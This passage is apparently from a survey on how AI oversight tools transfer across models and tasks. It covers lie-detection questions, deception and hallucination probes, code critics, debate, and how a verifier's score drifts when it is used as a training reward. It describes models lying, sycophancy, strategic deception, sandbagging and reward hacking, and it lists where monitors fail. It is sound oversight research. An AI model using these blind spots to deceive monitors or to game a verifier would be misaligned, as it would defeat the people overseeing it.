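In *How to Catch an AI Liar*, Pacchiardi, Chan and colleagues (2023) built a detector that needs no access to activations. After a suspect statement, they asked the model 48 fixed yes/no questions, such as whether Venezuela is in Asia or whether it is ever wrong to lie. Some of the questions were nonsense. They asked each question in a separate copy of the conversation, then used a logistic regression to turn the 48 answers into a probability that the statement was a lie.

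The researchers instructed GPT-3.5 to lie or to be honest and trained the detector on its statements. They then tested the detector without retraining it.

| Test | What changed | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 instructed to lie, new questions | Nothing else | Close to 1 |
| GPT-3.5 instructed to lie, new subject categories | Topic | Above 0.99 |
| Alpaca-7B and Vicuna-7B instructed to lie | Model | 0.88 and 0.80 |
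| Four versions of GPT-3 fine-tuned to lie | Model and method | 0.94 to 1.00 |
| Four versions of LLaMA-30B fine-tuned to lie | Model and method | 0.75 to 1.00 |
| Five versions of LLaMA-7B fine-tuned to lie | Model and method | 0.46 to 1.00 |
| Role-plays with a motive to lie, such as a sale | Type of lie | 0.76 |
| Agreeing with a user's wrong answer (sycophancy) | Type of lie | 0.42 |

The detector performed almost as well on new topics and usually only slightly worse on new models, although it failed on one version of LLaMA-7B. Its performance fell more on new types of lies. Using the probabilities the model gave to "yes" and "no", instead of only its answers, raised the AUC for sycophancy to 0.74, but not every service provides those probabilities.

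The detector may be measuring how likely a model is to keep lying, which would explain the pattern. Its scores correlated strongly (0.84 to 0.96) with the model's likelihood of lying in later answers. A model instructed to lie may answer all 48 questions oddly, but there is no reason to expect this from a model that has just flattered a user about a single question.

Pacchiardi and colleagues also give an example in which they say the detector predicted the effect of two similar instructions to stop lying. It put the chance of further lies at 76 percent after the first instruction and 17 percent after the second. But the paper reports that the model then lied 1 percent of the time after the first and 28 percent after the second, so either the prediction was wrong or the paper lists the numbers in the wrong order.

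One cutoff would have worked for many of the tests, but some needed a different one, and finding it requires labelled examples of the new kind of lie. All the models are several generations old, so the results are mainly of historical interest.

### Why a probe does not fit another model

A linear probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results. In a model with only two activations, true statements might sit at (2, 0) and false ones at (−2, 0). A probe with weights (1, 0) would score them 2 and −2. If a second model held the same information in its other activation, with true statements at (0, 2) and false ones at (0, −2), the same probe would score both 0.

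The number of activations per layer varies between models. Qwen3-4B has 2,560 and Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096, so a probe trained on one has the wrong number of weights for the other. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (Bakker and Louizos, 2026) found that ordinary probes did no better than chance even when moved between Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, which have the same number of layers and the same number of activations per layer.

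### Retraining on the same labelled text

If the labelled text still exists, a developer can run it through the new model, record the activations and fit new weights for the probe. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) did this for deception. It first reproduced Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' 2025 probe, which reads Llama 3.3 70B's activations after layer 22 to detect strategic deception. For new probes on Qwen3 models, it tried ten versions of the instructions to be honest or deceptive, at every layer. Layer 47 worked best for Qwen3 32B, so retraining a probe involves repeating this search as well as fitting new weights.

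Labeling is often the expensive part of training a detector. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (Obeso, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) used Claude 4 Sonnet to search the web for the names, dates and citations in other models' long answers and label each one as supported or not. A human checker agreed with 84 percent of 50 sampled labels. Labels made for one model's answers could also be used to train a probe on another model. A probe on Mistral-Small-24B scored about the same, within 0.02, whether it was trained on Mistral's own answers or on Llama-3.1-8B's.

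Labels for lies are harder to reuse across models, because one model may be able to correctly answer a question that another can't. Pacchiardi and colleagues had to select separate questions for each model, keeping only those it could answer correctly.

### Translating one model's activations into another's

Sometimes the labelled text is private or no longer exists. Alpman and Altun (2026), in *Train Once, Transfer Where?*, tested whether a probe can move without it. They ran pairs of models on the same 600 ordinary sentences, which needed no labels, and looked for the rotation R that brings the first model's activations (a) closest to the second's (b). That is the R with the smallest value of

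sum over the sentences of ‖R × a − b‖².

Applying R to the old probe's weights gives weights for the new model. In the two-activation example, R is a quarter turn that changes the weights from (1, 0) to (0, 1).

The researchers tried this with six models of about 4 to 12 billion parameters. They used logistic regression and a simpler "mean-shift" probe, whose weights are the average activations for one label minus the average for the other. TruthfulQA asks questions that invite popular misconceptions. In the sycophancy test, the probe predicts whether a model will change its answer to agree with the user.

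| Task | Probe | Trained on the model itself | Moved from another model |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | Logistic regression | 0.91 | 0.73 |
| TruthfulQA | Mean-shift | 0.87 | 0.82 |
| Sycophancy | Logistic regression | 0.82 | 0.62 |
| Sycophancy | Mean-shift | 0.78 | 0.71 |

The simpler probe scored lower than logistic regression on the original model but higher after the move, so a developer who chose between them by their original scores would have chosen the one that transferred worse. Logistic regression uses small variations in the activations, which Alpman and Altun found match poorly between models.

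More flexible maps had a similar drawback. They matched the activations for ordinary sentences more closely than the rotation did, but the probes they transferred were less accurate on every task. Unlike a rotation, a flexible map can reduce its error by shrinking directions in which the activations for ordinary sentences hardly vary, and some of those directions matter for telling true from false. Fitting the rotation on unlabelled text that resembled TruthfulQA, instead of on ordinary sentences, raised the transferred probe's AUC on that benchmark by nearly 0.05, to 0.86.

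These gains have limited practical value. On TruthfulQA, a probe moved using the original 600 sentences was about as good as a new one trained on 21 labelled examples from the target model. Averaging probes from several source models raised the equivalent number of examples to 27. Alpman and Altun recommend retraining wherever the original text is available.

Part of the loss on sycophancy arises because the same prompt can make one model give way and another hold firm. The models' behaviour agreed only slightly more than expected by chance (0.26 on a scale where 1 is full agreement). Across all 300 prompts, the researchers attribute 31 percent of the mean-shift probe's loss to such disagreements. No map can remove that part, because the correct labels differ between models. The test covered only 32 claims and four models.

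Other methods learn the map differently. *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps* (2026) also learns which layers of the two models correspond, and can match one layer to a combination of several. In *Ventriloquist LLMs* (2026), a classifier still worked on another model's final activations after a linear map converted them, but the researchers fitted the map on the classifier's own task.

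### Measuring distances to shared examples

Bakker and Louizos avoid fitting a map. They choose a few hundred examples, called anchors, and describe each new text by the angle between its activations and those of each anchor:

angle = arccos(h · a / (‖h‖ × ‖a‖)),

where h stands for the activations of the new text and a for those of the anchor. In the two-activation example, a true statement at (2, 0) and an anchor at (1, 1) are 45 degrees apart. The second model puts them at (0, 2) and (−1, 1), which are also 45 degrees apart. A probe trained on the angles can therefore work on either model. Every model gives one angle per anchor, however many activations it has, and the researchers combine all its layers so that they don't have to match layers between models.

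For the trivia questions in the table, the probe predicts which of two answers is right. For MATH-500, it predicts from the first 128 tokens of a solution whether the final answer will be correct. Bakker and Louizos chose which probe to move by testing the candidates on the other source models, without using labels from the target.

| Task | Target model | Trained on the target | Moved to the target |
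|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Average of six | 0.962 | 0.962 |
| SciQ | Average of six | 0.994 | 0.993 |
| TruthfulQA | Average of six | 0.891 | 0.731 |
| MATH-500 | Average of four | 0.818 | 0.780 |
| MATH-500 | GPT-OSS-20B | About 0.785 | 0.524 |

On GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, the moved mathematics probe barely beat guessing, although a probe trained on GPT-OSS-20B itself worked about as well as such probes did on the other models. Trivia probes still worked when moved to it. It was the only model in the mathematics test that sends each token through a few of many specialised subnetworks, but it also differs from the others in other ways, so the cause is unclear. The results on the source models, which were used to choose the probe, did not predict the failure, and it could be detected only with labelled solutions from GPT-OSS-20B.

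Much of the loss on TruthfulQA came from one target, Llama-3.2-3B, which was the worst at answering the questions. Its own probe worked well, but every probe from another model performed close to chance on it.

Bakker and Louizos got an AUC of 0.705 when they changed both the model and the task, moving from competition mathematics to the grade-school problems of GSM8K. An ordinary probe tested on GSM8K with its original model reached only 0.630. The angles may therefore help with new tasks as well as new models. On Alpman and Altun's tasks, however, the rotation beat the angle-based method by 0.11 with logistic regression and 0.19 with mean-shift probes.

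*Rift* (Nyoma, 2026) applied the same idea to lies. A probe trained on one family of small models detected lies by two other families with an average AUC of 0.93, or 0.82 when the way of eliciting the lies also changed. These results are encouraging, but each experiment used only a few dozen simple facts. In a related test within one model, every lie followed a request to play a fiction game, while the honest answers followed short, direct questions, so a probe could have scored well by recognising the game, as Nyoma acknowledges. The AUC of 0.82 is probably the better guide because it comes from a test in which that clue changed.

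### Probing a model that reads the text

A developer can also give the generator's text to a second model and probe that model's activations instead of the generator's. This works even if the generator is closed, and switching generators changes only the text that the second model reads.

In *Grounding Probes*, Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski (2026) used linear probes to find claims that the source passages do not support. A reader model processes the passages, the question and the response without generating any text, and the probe takes as input the reader's middle-layer activations, averaged over the response. They trained the probes on about 15,000 labelled responses from six generators, including GPT-4 and several Llama 2 models. Across four reader models, the AUC was between 0.879 and 0.894.

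Removing a generator from the training data had little effect on the probes' scores. The team estimated that it probably lowered them by no more than about 0.02, even when none of the test prompts appeared in training. All six generators date from 2023, so this is weak evidence about how well the probes would work on the models available in December 2026.

Changing the task could matter much more. The ranges in the table cover the four readers, and the last column comes from a dataset not used in training.

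| Task | Training dataset (RAGTruth) | New dataset (HaluEval) |
|---|---|---|
| Question answering | 0.858–0.870 | 0.837–0.943 |
| Summarisation | 0.770–0.838 | 0.643–0.704 |
| Dialogue | None in the dataset | 0.682–0.804 |

Dialogue was new to the probes, but summarisation was not, so training on a task under the same name did not protect them.

The overall figures also overstate the probes' performance. GPT-4 wrote unsupported claims in 9 percent of its responses and Mistral-7B in 56 percent, so a probe can raise its score by recognising which responses come from a weak generator. The best probe's AUC was 0.894 overall but averaged 0.857 when measured within each generator. Its default cutoff also worked badly for the two generators that rarely hallucinated.

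Asking the readers whether a response contained unsupported claims gave AUCs of only 0.42 to 0.73. Rathmayr and colleagues tried only one prompt, so better prompting might narrow the gap. A conventional classifier that marks unsupported passages in the text reached 0.864 on the same responses, not far behind the probes.

Obeso and colleagues had earlier tested five models as readers of one another's answers. They trained the probe and also slightly adjusted the reader. The AUC on another model's answers was typically within 0.02 to 0.04 of the AUC on the reader's own. Larger readers did better, and every reader did worse on answers from larger models, possibly because those answers contain correct facts that a small reader hasn't learned.

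A model's own activations may not be the best place to look for its hallucinations. Gupta and Buscaldi (2026), in *External Observers May See More Clearly*, trained classifiers to locate the exact token where Mistral-7B's hallucinations began, using activations from either Mistral itself or the much smaller SmolLM2-1.7B. SmolLM2's activations gave slightly better results with three of the five classifiers and slightly worse results with the other two. The result is preliminary because the test contained only 57 such tokens and the researchers trained each classifier once.

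This method suits hallucinations better than lies, because a reader can check whether a passage supports a claim regardless of who wrote the claim. Whether a false claim is a lie depends on what the generator knew. The reader has no access to that knowledge, though it can detect when a statement looks false or evasive.

### From invented names to wrong mathematics

Obeso and colleagues also tested whether probes trained to find fabricated names, dates and citations could recognise wrong answers to mathematics problems. The model stayed the same, but the subject and type of error changed. The table gives AUCs for probes that did not alter the model. The baselines need no training and measure the model's uncertainty, for instance by checking whether repeated answers agree in meaning.

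| Test | Llama-3.1-8B: probe | Best baseline | Llama-3.3-70B: probe | Best baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long factual answers (as in training) | 0.854 | 0.760 | 0.867 | 0.714 |
| Long medical answers | 0.856 | 0.665 | 0.873 | 0.647 |
| Mathematics | 0.845 | 0.852 | 0.864 | 0.793 |

The probes detected wrong mathematics solutions almost as well as invented facts. But the baselines did better on mathematics than on facts, so wrong solutions may be easier to detect. For the smaller model, the best baseline slightly beat the probe. Solution length could also have helped. The researchers scored each solution by its most suspicious token, so a long solution had more chances of a high score, and models tend to write more on problems they get wrong.

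The medical result is the better evidence of transfer, because the probes kept their accuracy while the baselines got worse. Answer length mattered more than subject. When tested on long answers, probes trained on short trivia answers scored about 0.10 lower than those trained on long answers, and training on more short answers did not close the gap. When tested on short answers, probes trained on long answers scored less than 0.05 lower than those trained on short ones.

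### One signal of truth or several?

If models represented truth in a single way, a probe trained on simple facts should also catch lies about sales, mathematics or a user's opinions. Some researchers have reported probes that generalise widely and concluded that models have a general "truth direction". Others have found probes that fail on new tasks and argued that models represent truth in several separate ways.

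In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) argue that both are partly right. They trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B with five kinds of true and false statement: definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics. Probes trained on any one kind worked well on the other four and on most existing tests of strategic deception, including hiding insider trading and deliberately underperforming. The probes failed on two other kinds of lie, with AUCs of about 0.55.

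One test was for sycophancy. The model answered a science question, then got the same question from a user who claimed expertise and preferred a different answer. If the model switched to the user's answer, that counted as a lie. In the other test, the researchers told the model to pretend to be dishonest, so that a true statement broke the user's expectation and counted as the lie. A probe would score 0 on this test if it detected literal falsehood and 1 if it detected broken expectations, but the probes scored neither.

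However, a single probe trained on all the datasets together did well on all of them. Ying and colleagues conclude that a general truth direction exists and that training on one kind of statement fails to find it. But such a probe could be combining separate signals. If one activation marked false facts and an unrelated one marked sycophancy, a probe with weights (1, 1) would detect both but would not help with a third kind of lie. As with the verifier trained on 14 subjects, the informative test would be to leave one kind of lie out of training and test the probe on it.

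Ying and colleagues also found narrower directions, each specific to one kind of statement. After they removed the general directions from the activations, probes trained on one kind of statement still worked on that kind but were close to chance on the others. Pushing the activations along the narrower directions made the model more confident in correct answers, while pushing along the general direction slightly reduced its accuracy. The model may therefore not use the general direction, even though a probe can read it.

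The team could predict almost perfectly how well a probe would transfer between two datasets (R² = 0.98). For probes with weights w₁ and w₂, they calculated

w₁ᵀΣw₂ / √(w₁ᵀΣw₁ × w₂ᵀΣw₂),

where Σ describes how the activations vary in the test data. This is the correlation between the two probes' scores on that data. If the second probe is nearly perfect there, a first probe whose scores agree with it must do well too, so the close fit is not very surprising. The formula also requires a probe already trained on the new kind of lie, which is just what a developer lacks.

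The question-based detector and these probes both failed on sycophancy, but sycophancy may not always be lying. A model that defers to a self-described expert might have changed its estimate of the right answer, in which case a truth probe should not flag it. Probes trained on sycophancy do detect it, with AUCs above 0.95, but they could be detecting deference rather than lying. Training a model to be an assistant seems to make probes trained on other kinds of truth worse at detecting sycophancy. Their AUC on sycophancy was 0.74 in the base version of Llama-3.3-70B and 0.62 in the chat version.

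Some probes fail on new tasks because they read the wrong layer. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), probes trained on plain statements were nearly perfect on them from layer 4 onwards. But on negated statements, such as "Paris is not in France", the probes at layers 4 to 10 ranked the false statement above the true one in almost every pair. Probes at middle layers worked on both kinds of statement.

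*Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) reports a similar effect for lies. Probes trained and tested on instructed lies were 100 percent accurate at all five layers tested. Probes trained on instructed lies and tested on spontaneous ones were 50 percent accurate at layer 20 and 87 percent accurate at layer 35. Testing only on instructed lies would not have shown that layer 35 works better for spontaneous ones.

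*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) proposes training a separate probe for each type of deception instead of a universal detector. The researchers trained several probes on Gemma 2 9B, tested them on ten sets of deceptive responses, and compared the best all-round probe with the best one for each set. But they chose the best probe for each set by its score on that same set, which exaggerates the advantage of specialised probes. A developer who doesn't know what kind of lie to expect could not choose probes this way.

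## Critics and debate on tasks outside their training

Unlike the detectors in the previous section, which return a score, a critic writes out what is wrong with an answer and where, so that a person can check the objection or a model can act on it. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a program that is supposed to open files only inside a directory called "/safedir", and that checks whether the file's path starts with that name. A scorer might give the program 0.1, from which a programmer would learn only that something is probably wrong. The critic quoted the faulty check and explained that a directory with a similar name, such as "/safedir-old", would also pass.

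Scoring and criticising are partly separate abilities. *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2025) measured both in a critic for code. Before training, the critic's average F1 score for telling correct programs from wrong ones was 61. Training it to imitate good critiques raised the score to 69, but a generator that revised its programs after reading the critiques solved 8.4 percent of contest problems, the same as with the untrained critic. Reinforcement learning then raised the share solved to 11.8 percent, while the F1 score hardly changed.

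Research on critics and debate often combines two separate questions. The first is whether a trained skill transfers, for example whether a critic trained on code finds more errors in essays than the same model did before training. The second is whether a procedure, such as showing a judge a critique before it decides, helps in a new domain. A procedure can help without any training, so a trained critic's success in a new domain shows that its training transferred only if it does better there than the untrained model.

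### CriticGPT

McAleese and colleagues built CriticGPT at OpenAI from a model in the GPT-4 family. They paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and to describe each bug. The contractors also checked that an existing critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts, then ranked several critiques of the altered code. The researchers trained a reward model to predict these rankings and used it to train CriticGPT by reinforcement learning.

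On inserted bugs, contractors preferred model-written critiques to human ones more than 80 percent of the time. The researchers estimated that ChatGPT would need about 30 times as much pre-training computation to catch as many of these bugs as CriticGPT. On natural errors in ChatGPT's code, contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones 63 percent of the time. Part of this drop in preference may be unrelated to transfer, because people had already caught these natural errors once, so they were easier for human reviewers.

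A better test of transfer compares CriticGPT with a version of ChatGPT that had a similar amount of training. CriticGPT found more natural errors and made fewer false complaints, so some of the skill it learned on inserted bugs carried over. But it also learned to leave out kinds of error that were rare among the inserted bugs. It could be less thorough on natural errors than the standard ChatGPT, which had far more training, unless the researchers added a search for longer critiques.

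McAleese and colleagues ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training data that a contractor had rated "flawless". Most of these tasks did not involve code. When CriticGPT reported a problem, a contractor reviewed the answer alongside the critique, and agreed in 24 percent of these cases that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. When other contractors re-rated "flawless" answers without critiques, they gave similarly low ratings only 6 percent of the time.

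This is good evidence that the procedure helps outside code, but it only weakly supports the claim that the critic's skill transferred. The critic selected the answers behind the 24 percent figure, and persuasive critiques may have swayed some contractors. ChatGPT without critic training might also have found many of the same problems, but the researchers did not report that comparison.

An early GPT-4-sized predecessor of CriticGPT was less useful on harder code, even though its training was also on code. McAleese and colleagues collected correct and incorrect solutions to difficult contest problems and asked contractors to pick the correct one within 20 minutes, without running code. The model's critiques did not help significantly. The researchers suspect that it used too little computation, since ChatGPT had needed many attempts to find a correct solution.

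OpenAI later put a code reviewer into regular use. Trębacz (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, reports that it reviews every internal pull request and that over 80 percent of developers' reactions are positive. Those reactions show that developers find the comments useful, but they don't measure how many errors the reviewer misses. Real use also exposed difficulties that fixed benchmarks had not.

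### A critic trained with one code generator

Xie and colleagues trained their critic without human ratings. The critic and the generator both started as Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, and training changed only the critic. For each practice problem, drawn from a set of 18,820, the generator wrote a program, the critic commented on it, and the generator revised it. The critic received a reward of 1 if the revised program passed all the tests and 0 otherwise.

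The researchers compared eight critiques of the same program at a time and gave each one a learning signal of

(reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards.

If two of the eight critiques lead to a passing program, those two get +1.7 each and the other six get −0.6 each. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, the critic learns nothing from that program.

This reward depends on the generator as well as the critique. Correct advice earns no reward if Qwen cannot follow it, and advice worded to suit Qwen may not suit another model. A new generator therefore changes both the errors a critic has to find and the model that has to act on its advice.

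The table shows the percentage of problems solved after up to five rounds of criticism and revision. The untrained critic is Qwen2.5-Coder-32B given only a prompt.

| Generator | Test | No critic | Untrained critic | Trained critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B (used in training) | CodeContests | 7.9 | 9.2 | 16.2 |
| | LiveCodeBench | 30.5 | 29.6 | 33.4 |
| | MBPP+ | 77.8 | 76.0 | 78.7 |
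| GPT-4o | CodeContests | 20.6 | 19.5 | 25.5 |
| | LiveCodeBench | 32.3 | 35.5 | 34.1 |
| | MBPP+ | 77.7 | 76.1 | 77.9 |

The trained critic's average lead over the untrained one was 4.5 points with the generator it was trained with and 2.1 points with GPT-4o, so about half of the benefit transferred. On LiveCodeBench with GPT-4o, the untrained critic did better, but only by one or two problems if the test had about 112, as the percentages imply.

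The results on CodeContests were more encouraging. With the trained critic, both generators repaired about 10 percent of their wrong programs, compared with 4 percent for Qwen and 7 percent for GPT-4o with the untrained critic. However, with the trained critic, GPT-4o also broke 15 percent of its correct programs, while Qwen broke 11 percent.

Xie and colleagues describe these results as evidence that a weaker critic can help a stronger model. That description fits CodeContests, where GPT-4o without help solved far more problems than Qwen, but the two models were about equally good on the other two tests. Both models are far behind the leading models of December 2026.

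The researchers also tested the critic on JudgeBench, which contains pairs of GPT-4o answers about general knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code. The critic chose the better answer 64.3 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Its score was similar to Claude 3.5 Sonnet's, and it did best on code. But Qwen2.5-Coder could already answer some general questions, so the score doesn't measure how much the critic's training on code added.

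### Critics trained on other tasks

*Critique-RL* (2025) tests a mathematics critic on a wider set of subjects. The critic is based on Qwen2.5-7B, and in one experiment it criticized the answers of a reasoning model of the same size. After criticism, the reasoning model's accuracy rose by 2.0 points to 86.6 percent on MATH-500, and by 8.8 points to 30.4 percent on TheoremQA, which adds physics, finance and engineering to mathematics. Criticism removed a similar share of errors on both, 13 percent on MATH-500 and 11 percent on TheoremQA. That suggests little loss from the change of subject, although TheoremQA still includes a lot of mathematics.

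To find out why a critic fails in a new setting, researchers have to change the generator and the task separately. *Training Advisors for LLM Agents from Task Outcomes* (2026) does this with critics that learn by advising Qwen3-4B on MuSiQue, a set of questions that take several steps to answer. Some tests keep the questions and change the generator, for example to the much larger Kimi K3. Others keep Qwen3-4B and change the task to web research or customer service, and a third group changes both.

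Learning to criticise can also make a model better at solving problems. *Critique-Coder* (2025) reports that a model trained partly on judging code scored 6.1 points higher on logic puzzles than its starting model, and 4.0 points higher than a model given only ordinary reinforcement learning on code. The training carried over to a new subject, but the puzzles didn't test whether the model had become better at judging other models' work.

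### Debate as a procedure

In 2018, Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate, in which two models argue for opposite answers before a judge, who may be a person or a weaker model. Exposing the other's mistakes helps each debater win, so the judge may only need to settle the disputed point instead of solving the whole problem. They proposed training models through debate, but many experiments only prompt existing models to argue, which tests the procedure without testing how well models debate after being trained to do it.

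In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) ran prompted debates on nine tasks. In three, the debaters could read an article the judge could not see, and a tool checked whether their quotations were genuine. In the other six, the judge saw everything the debaters saw. Gemini Pro 1.5 played both debaters. The table compares each judge's accuracy after a debate with its accuracy when answering alone.

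| Judge | Judge lacks the article | Judge sees the whole question (text tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | No better | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better | Slightly better |
| Gemini Pro 1.0 | Better | No significant difference |
| Gemini Pro 1.5 | Better | Worse |

Debate clearly helped when the judge lacked information, but letting the judge read the article worked better, so much of the benefit seems to have come from giving the judge facts. When the judge already had the facts, debate could help only by improving the judge's reasoning, and it rarely did. Of 12 logic debates that the strongest judge got wrong, 11 were due to its own logical errors, often after the losing debater had correctly pointed out the flaw.

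Debate beat consultancy, in which a single model argues for an answer and the judge questions it. But consultancy was a weak baseline because the researchers made the consultant defend the wrong answer half the time.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) used a fairer baseline and newer models. One model proposes an answer it believes, and a critic decides whether to agree. In the paper's version of consultancy, the proposer argues without a critic. The judge always sees the whole problem. The table shows how much the critic improved the judge's macro-F1.

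| Proposer and critic | Judge | Task | Gain over consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Contest programming | 14.0 points |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Contest programming | 1.4 points |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Contest programming | −0.2 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Visual logic puzzles | 14.0 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Visual logic puzzles | 15.7 points |

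The results varied more between pairs of models on the same programming task than between programming and logic. Elasky and colleagues found that debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the two pairs with no gain, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's view instead of testing it. This explanation is tentative because it rests on only five pairs. A simpler prompt also halved the first pair's gain to 7.3 points.

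The three successful pairs also improved in mathematics, according to a follow-up by the same researchers, *When does debate help a weak judge?* The procedure therefore works in three subjects, but a program can check the answers in all three. It is not yet known whether it helps in subjects without such a check.

Nearly all the benefit came from the critic's first statement, and further rounds of argument made no measurable difference. A developer could therefore get nearly the same benefit from a single critique at lower cost. For these tasks, the quality of the critic matters more than continued debate.

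People may benefit from debate more than models do. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated claims about little-known technologies. Human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent. Among model judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8 to 90.4 percent, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3 to 78.9 percent, a difference that was not quite statistically significant.

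The researchers also tested whether a corrected belief carries over to a related question. After a debate about American policy on supersonic aircraft in the 1970s, for example, they might ask about an accident in 2000. Accuracy rose from 50.6 to 58.4 percent, or about seven more correct answers from 89 people. The researchers conclude that the benefit transfers, but the p-value was 1.0, so the test does not statistically support this. The experiment also measures what a judge learns from one debate, rather than a trained skill or the usefulness of debate in a new domain.

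### Training debaters and moderators

Studies that train debaters mostly test them on the kind of task they trained on. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), training raised the judge's accuracy by 4 points on QuALITY, a reading test in which the judge cannot see the story. *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (2025) measures how well debate strategies generalise to other questions, but these also come from QuALITY. Neither study shows that a debater trained on stories would be more useful in a debate about mathematics or law.

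Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Gemini model to write mathematics solutions and to criticise them before a weaker, fixed judge. The solver's accuracy on new problems peaked at 74.7 percent, compared with 72.6 percent when the judge saw no critique. These problems came from the same collection as the training problems, so the experiment tests only the mildest kind of change in questions. The researchers call transfer to domains without checkable answers the most important open question.

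In preliminary experiments from that work, critics that did not train alongside the solver did no better than having no critic, and some did worse. A critic may therefore have to keep up with a generator that is still learning, which is harder than working with the fixed generators in Xie and colleagues' tests.

The researchers also trained the critic with the correct answers available. It learned to recognise wrong solutions, but was slow to learn how to convince the judge of the truth. Even if a critic's ability to find errors transferred perfectly, the critic might have to relearn how to persuade a new judge.

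The clearest tests across subjects come from a different kind of debate, in which several models discuss a problem to reach a better answer, without a weaker judge. *Group Perspective Matters* (2026) trains small controllers that regulate how the models influence one another, so that the models don't simply conform. The controllers use similarity scores instead of the text of the arguments, which should make them easier to transfer between subjects. The table shows accuracy with GPT-4o-mini as the debater.

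| Test | Debate without controllers | Controllers trained on mathematics | Controllers trained on question answering |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 72.0% | 76.0% | 83.5% |
| GPQA Diamond | 40.0% | 45.0% | 48.0% |

The controllers trained on mathematics achieved about a third of the possible gain on TruthfulQA and five eighths of it on GPQA Diamond. GPQA Diamond has only 198 questions, so its 5-point gain amounts to about ten questions. Controllers trained on question answering scored about 4 points lower on two mathematics tests than controllers trained on mathematics. The paper calls the loss from changing domains slight, but on TruthfulQA the mathematics-trained controllers lost most of the possible gain.

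*Meta-Moderator* (2026) trains a model to decide whether a debate is worth continuing and when the group is ready to answer. After training on grade-school mathematics and MMLU, a broad set of multiple-choice questions, the moderator improved accuracy on harder mathematics and on StrategyQA, yes/no questions that take several steps of reasoning. The tests are new, but their subjects are close to the training material. Both projects train models to manage a discussion, which may transfer more easily than finding errors, because a moderator can often tell that models disagree without knowing which is right.

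## Using a verifier to train a model it has not seen

Most of the verifiers described so far judged or selected finished outputs. When a verifier's score is instead used as a training reward, training changes the generator's outputs. Because of this response shift, even a verifier trained on that generator's own outputs has to judge outputs unlike its training data.

The training loop has four steps:

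1. The generator writes several outputs for each question.
2. The verifier scores them.
3. Training makes high-scoring outputs more likely and low-scoring ones less likely.
4. The changed generator writes the next batch, and the loop repeats.

Suppose half of a generator's outputs are correct, 49 percent contain ordinary mistakes, and 1 percent contain an unusual mistake that the verifier scores too highly. The verifier accepts 80 percent of the correct outputs, 10 percent of the ordinary mistakes and all of the unusual ones. In each round of training, the share of each kind of output grows or shrinks in proportion to its acceptance rate.

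| Round | Correct | Ordinary mistakes | Unusual mistakes | Accepted by the verifier | Verdicts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 49% | 1% | 46% | 84% |
| 1 | 87% | 11% | 2% | 73% | 79% |
| 3 | 96% | 0% | 4% | 81% | 77% |
| 10 | 84% | 0% | 16% | 83% | 67% |
| 20 | 37% | 0% | 63% | 93% | 29% |

Selecting outputs without training filters them only once, so it gives the round 1 result, where 87 percent of the remaining outputs are correct. Training repeats the filtering and does even better at first, but the unusual mistakes grow by a quarter relative to correct outputs in every round and eventually outnumber them. The verifier accepts more outputs each round, so its scores do not show when to stop. Testing the verifier before training would not help much either, because the unusual mistakes account for only 1 point of its 16-point error rate.

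Real training is less regular than this, and developers try to limit the drift. They often stop early, or train the generator to maximise

average verifier score − λ × KL(trained generator ‖ original generator),

where the KL divergence measures how far the generator's outputs have moved from the original ones, and a larger λ keeps them closer.

*No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026), a survey of verifiers for robots, gives different requirements for verifiers that rank candidates and verifiers used as rewards. A verifier that ranks candidates needs good average accuracy, because the process that produced the candidates was not optimized to exploit the verifier's errors. A verifier used as a reward must have no region of wrongly scored inputs that the search can reach.

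Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured the rise and fall in 2022, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used a large reward model in place of true human preferences and trained smaller reward models on its labels. When they trained generators against the small models, the small models' scores kept rising, while the large model's score rose and then fell. The large model's score roughly followed d × (α − β × ln d), where d is the square root of the KL divergence and α and β are constants fitted for each reward model.

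### Accuracy on the trained generator's outputs

In *Scaling Test-Time Compute Without Verification or RL is Suboptimal*, Setlur, Rajaraman and colleagues (2025) used a toy problem to see what happens to a verifier's accuracy during training. The generator receives five numbers and has to double each one and add 5. For 1, 2, 5, 3 and 8, a correct response contains 7, 9, 15, 11 and 21 in a row, possibly after some failed attempts. The generator and verifier were both versions of GPT-2 XL, a small model from 2019.

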